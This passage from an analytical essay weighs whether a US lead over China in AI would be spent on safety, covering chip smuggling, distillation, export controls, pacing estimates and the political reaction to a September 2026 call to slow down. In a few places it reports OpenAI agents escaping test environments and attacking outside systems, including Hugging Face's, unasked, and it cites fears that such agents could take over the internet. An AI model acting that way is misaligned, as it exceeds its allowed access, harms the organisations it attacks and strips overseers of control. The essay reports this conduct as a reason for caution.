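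Smuggling is one way around the controls. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips by early 2025. Some were legal when it got them, but around 10,000 were H100s, which the controls had always banned. Amodei argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone the roughly $100 billion that a million chips might cost. This now looks too optimistic. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Pensalwar and colleagues put the total value of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. That is still far less than a million chips might cost, so he may yet be right that smuggling on that scale would be hard to hide.

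Chinese companies have also rented chips that they couldn't buy. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. This was legal because US rules covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. In 2025 Amodei worried less about rented chips than about exported ones, because the United States can cut off access to rented chips at any moment. However, a customer keeps any model it has already trained. The November rule should make renting much harder, but it is too new to have had a visible effect on Chinese models.

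Distillation is another way around the shortage. After a seven-month investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China concluded in November 2026 that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic thinks that distilling a model effectively still takes a minimum amount of compute, so chip controls may help a little.

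The committees were most worried about cyberattacks. In September an American AI company reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete software exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners five months earlier. On that company's evidence, keeping a powerful model from the public did not give the US a long lead in this area.

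Stolen weights would be worse than distillation, because the thief would get the whole model at once. Chip controls offer less protection against theft, since running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one.

Other causes did not involve cheating. Amodei credited DeepSeek with real innovations in efficiency and expected laboratories in both countries to adopt them. Publishing such work helps everyone, but it helps followers more because they have more to learn. DeepSeek's timing was also lucky. In early 2025, training models to reason with reinforcement learning was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, and several companies could afford that. Amodei expected this advantage to disappear as spending rose into the hundreds of millions, and export controls to greatly widen the gap in chips. Nearly two years later, the US lead in models is at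 most the seven to ten months he estimated then.

Nobody has worked out how much each of these causes contributes, and premise 2 depends on the answer. Better enforcement could lengthen the lead considerably if smuggling, renting and distillation explain most of China's progress, but it will achieve less than hoped if good engineering and open publication explain most of it. The House committees and Anthropic favour the first explanation, and 祁 leans towards the second.

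### Whether the controls backfire

Critics argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say the restrictions may have forced China to develop a cheaper and more self-sufficient industry. They point out that Beijing sought to create demand for Chinese chips by discouraging its laboratories from buying H200s, which were better than the domestic alternatives.

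Anthropic replies that Beijing started its big semiconductor programmes years before the controls and that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that imported chips would slow China's efforts to make its own. Amodei conceded to ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but said the critical period would be over by 2030 at the latest. On that timetable, it is reasonable to accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in the late 2030s in exchange for a lead now. But if AGI takes until 2040, the United States may lose its advantage in chips before it needs a safety buffer.

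Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that the controls have failed to achieve their own goal, because the gap narrowed during three years of tightening. They note that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of usage on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. But Chinese models may be popular because they are cheap, so usage is weak evidence of how capable they are. The narrowing gap is better evidence, but it might have narrowed faster without controls, a possibility Chhabra asked the senators to consider. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories complain that a shortage of chips is holding them back, and they have little reason to invent a weakness. The controls have therefore probably slowed China somewhat, but this doesn't show that they have created a long lead.

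The controls may also make cooperation on safety harder. The 2025 Cairo Review essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that no worldwide safety rules can work without China, and that US policy has blocked progress towards them. It also warns that Beijing might act against Taiwan, where the most advanced AI chips are made, if it thought American companies were close to AGI. China has already retaliated by banning some exports of critical minerals and rare earths.

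Anthropic believes the opposite, that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. Amodei had heard that American delegations found little Chinese interest in AI safety, though he hadn't been part of them. The Cairo Review essayist, however, was in Paris in February 2025 when China presented a new network of AI safety organisations. Neither account is strong evidence about whether chip controls affect China's willingness to talk.

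The June order on Anthropic's models probably did more damage to US allies' trust in the United States. The day after it, the Chinese company Z.ai released a model that it advertised as free of borders, and Japan's Sakana promoted its own model as having no export control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser think foreign users will be slow to forget how suddenly the US government cut them off.

The United States can slow its own laboratories without China's trust, so this objection doesn't defeat the buffer argument. It matters more once the buffer runs out. Aschenbrenner wanted to use the lead to offer China a deal on safety, and China would have to believe that the country restricting its chips would honor that deal.

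## Whether a lead would be spent on safety or on capability

Premise 3 requires whoever controls the lead to slow down and use the time for safety. For years, people could only argue about whether a leader would do this. In September 2026, the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development while the United States was ahead of China, and the government had to respond.

### Why a lead might make caution easier

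People usually take fewer risks when nobody is close behind them. Amodei's version, from early 2025, is that a clear lead over China would weaken the main objection to American safety laws. Bill Drexel makes a related argument from the hawkish side in *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), written for the Washington think tank CNAS. He expects very little cooperation from China, so he thinks near-equality between the two countries would probably cause a race to the bottom in standards. He concludes that the United States should extend its lead "to the greatest extent possible".

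This is a good reason to avoid a close race, but Drexel doesn't propose using the lead to slow down. He wants the United States to expand its computing power, data and talent, and to talk less about risks when it promotes American AI abroad. A country that always extends its lead as far as it can will never decide that the lead is big enough to let it slow down. The case is weakest in assuming that leaders will slow down once they are far enough ahead, because hardly anyone except Amodei, who guesses two years, says how far that is.

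### Why the wish to lead might prevent caution

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as acting mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. A country that races has two priorities, to avoid slowing its own development and to slow its competitors. Using a safety buffer conflicts with the first priority because it means slowing its own development.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the racers' view with a prisoner's dilemma. A country gets a payoff of 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. Racing gives a country the higher payoff whatever its rival does. A government that believed in these payoffs would keep racing even if it knew China had stopped, so a longer lead wouldn't change its mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the payoffs because they think racing makes war and loss of control more likely.

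Their definition doesn't fit everyone who wants a lead. Aschenbrenner and Amodei wanted one partly so that somebody would be able to slow down. But such intentions may not last until it is time to act on them. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite reports that it broke this promise, and OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024.

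In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes a similar attitude among lawmakers, which he calls the Regulation Sacrifice. It is the belief that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Someone who believes this would refuse to give up a month even with a ten-year lead. In May 2025, when the United States was several months ahead, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China. The ban didn't become law.

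Supporters of the Regulation Sacrifice promise a lasting lead, faster innovation and better security, and Abiri argues that all three promises are false. On the first, he notes that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. His reply to the second is the least convincing here. He argues that good regulation often speeds up innovation, but much of the research he relies on is about environmental rules, and a rule meant to slow AI development would presumably slow it.

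Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should probably run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race if they can. Goldstein and Salib argue that the United States and China likewise have more reason for a truce the closer they are in the AI race.

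A lead makes a truce less attractive to the leader because it raises the leader's chance of winning a race. Suppose that winning is worth W to the United States, losing is worth −D and a truce is worth zero. If the United States wins with probability q, racing has an expected value of qW − (1 − q)D, so a truce is better when q is less than D/(W + D). If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the United States is better off with a truce when its chance of winning is below 75%.

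Goldstein and Salib also concede that if AI progress speeds up further AI progress, each extra step ahead is worth more than the last, so a country that is winning has reason to race harder. That matters more now than it did in March 2025, because several companies say AI has begun to speed up AI research. Their weakest premise is that a truce is possible, since each side would have to believe that the other wasn't racing in secret.

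Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, like Anthropic, thinks a US lead helps talks with China. He said in June 2026 that China was willing to discuss AI because America was ahead. This is compatible with Goldstein and Salib's argument, since a lead may make the follower keener to talk and the leader less willing to make concessions.

### What slowing down would cost

Some safety measures cost very little. In 2025 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, looked at proposals to make large AI companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for dangerous abilities. He guessed the tests might cost $25 million, about a thousandth of the cost of a very large training run. People at AI companies told him the true figure, including staff time and delays, was nearer 1%. He allowed another 1% for outside audits and for tracking the location of chips. With that 2% spent on safety,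 a country that could have trained a model ten times as large as its rival's could still train one about 9.8 times as large.

If the cost of a given level of ability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, a 2% increase in training costs amounts to a delay of about five days. Alexander accepts that he could be wrong by a factor of ten and that there might be ten such rules. Ten rules that each added 10% would double the cost, causing a six-month delay that could use up the whole current model lead. His estimate also doesn't cover pacing, which means developing frontier AI below the maximum speed so that safety work can keep up.

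In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published in October by the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks whether it would weaken the United States against China. Pacing might mean, for instance, that companies cap the computing power they use for research while still running their existing models for customers.

Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading US laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. But not all research can happen in parallel, so 3.5 times the compute gives only about 1.9 times the speed. These two figures imply that speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, which gives the US laboratory the following options.

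| Share of its compute used for research | Research compute relative to the rival | Research speed relative to the rival | Share left for safety and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 | 1.9 | 0% |
| 57% | 2 | 1.4 | 43% |
| 29% | 1 | 1 | 71% |

In the last row the US laboratory works at about half its top speed, and its rival still doesn't gain on it. The formula L/(1 − s) gives a less hopeful answer because it assumes that both countries have the same top speed. If Parrack is right, the United States could slow down considerably without losing any of its lead.

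The United States would also keep a large advantage in the use of AI. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left as China to run AI in its economy and armed forces.

Parrack suspects that working at full speed may not be much faster than working more carefully. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from test environments and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

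This speed figure is hard to reconcile with the record. A laboratory that did research 1.9 times as fast as its rival should gain almost 11 months on it every year, but the US model lead has not grown at that rate. Either the speed advantage is smaller than Parrack thinks, or Chinese laboratories are copying much of what the Americans discover. Parrack worries about copying and theft, and argues that pacing would give American companies time to improve their security.

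One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute when the United States can't. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* supports this worry, arguing that what matters is whether China can concentrate enough chips in one laboratory, and that it probably has enough to match American training runs of about 100,000 chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly attributes China's competitive models to its ability to concentrate compute on a few priorities.

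On Parrack's figures, a project with every AI chip in China would have a ninth of the American total. A US company with 20% of American compute would still have 1.8 times as much as that project, but would do research only about 1.3 times as fast, so it could slow down much less. This would be a large sacrifice for China, which would have no compute left to run its models for anyone.

The second and seemingly most serious objection is that export controls might fail. Alexander cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that allowing sales of better chips to China could cut the American compute advantage from at least 10:1 to about 2:1. If Parrack's ratio fell from 9:1 to 2:1 and Chinese laboratories shared the gain equally, the leading US laboratory would have about 80% as much compute as its Chinese rival, so it would have nothing to spare for pacing.

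Finally, the United States might lose its lead by accident, perhaps because it overestimated the gap or didn't know about an unreleased Chinese model. A company that has moved chips from capability research to safety can move them back. This would help less if AI were already improving itself quickly, because a rival that got ahead might pull away before the company could respond.

### The test in September 2026

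On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet.

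Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now wanted an extra "year or two" for alignment work. He didn't want to halt training, and he said coordinated pacing would not sacrifice America's lead.

A year or two is much longer than the US model lead of three to eight months, so the plan depends on China slowing down too or on American companies having the kind of spare research speed that Parrack describes. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators in every frontier company, then setting common limits among companies in democracies, and finally trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

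Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both said that day that they shared Amodei's concerns. Donald Trump responded the next day that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins" (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no details, and suggested that winning would itself help with the risks. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China", and he wanted the companies to take the lead on safety.

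Bessent's position was less fixed. A few days before Amodei's essay, he said that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*, 2026). Four days after the essay, he told Axios that the United States was open to discussing shared risks with China (Curi and Caputo, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China*, 2026). In October he criticised AI "alarmism" but conceded that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable (International Business Times, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*, 2026).

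On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it called for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and that Trump described it as "morally binding". White House adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

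Trump also discussed AI with Xi Jinping that month, and they agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. But Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026).

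The dialogue includes exchanges on testing models but no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi, in Shenzhen, urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. These positions roughly match what Goldstein and Salib predict for a leader and a follower, though China would also benefit if America slowed down and China didn't.

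Trump's officials want to stay ahead, and Amodei wants talks on safety while the United States keeps its chip controls. Chinese officials have reason to distrust both positions, which could easily look like containment to them. A hostile Guancha report on Bessent's June speech cited the Foreign Ministry's position that the two countries should develop and govern AI together.

### Officials and companies

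The officials' response is strong evidence against premise 3 for the current administration. Trump gave America's lead as a reason to keep going. A hawk could reply that a lead of three to eight months is too short to use for safety and that a two-year lead would be different. But Trump's argument doesn't depend on the size of the lead, and if winning AI means winning everything, a two-year lead is worth protecting too.

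The administration has been willing to risk part of the lead for other purposes, as when it allowed the H200 sales. Alexander observes that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including Sacks, also supported chip exports, which could shrink the US lead far more than the rules would. Protecting that lead therefore can't be their only reason for opposing the rules.

Sacks told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their companies' unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending that they needed permission. He added that they had a selfish motive, since they could be liable for a damaging cyberattack. He was right that they could act alone, but a company that slowed down alone would probably fall behind its American competitors long before China caught up. The lead over China is shared among American companies, so none of them can decide alone how to use it.

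The companies' record so far is mixed. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and had begun working with them by November. That is a real concession, but a much smaller one than stopping a training run. Altman said he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 over safety concerns. OpenAI also cancelled a release, but on the day of the White House accord it announced products designed to make AI more persistent and independent. The companies may sincerely support pacing, but they have shown much more willingness to slow down together than alone.

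### What could bind a leader

Legislation would solve the companies' problem most directly, because it would apply to all of them. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also pace frontier development and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people controlling the process. Amodei opposed a complete stop, partly because he didn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

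Congress would have to pass such a law despite Johnson's objection. The law could address it by suspending the speed limit if the US lead fell below a set number of months. This would commit the government to spending only part of the lead, but it would require a measure of the lead that both hawks and safety researchers trusted.

Embedded evaluators could check whether companies obeyed a limit. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and wants them to have employee-like access so they can examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. Under a voluntary scheme, they can report a broken promise but can't make a company stop. A law could give a regulator the power to stop a company and let the evaluators supply the evidence.

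A verified agreement with China would be the hardest to get and the most valuable. Goldstein and Salib suggest a joint US-Chinese laboratory for frontier AI, with inspections elsewhere to check that neither country was secretly building a better system. Like Katzke and Futerman, they think large computing facilities would be hard to hide. They cite the New START treaty, under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear arsenals, as a precedent, but acknowledge that its inspections broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine.

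If such an agreement slowed both countries equally, the lead wouldn't shrink. A country three months ahead could then slow down for as long as one two years ahead.
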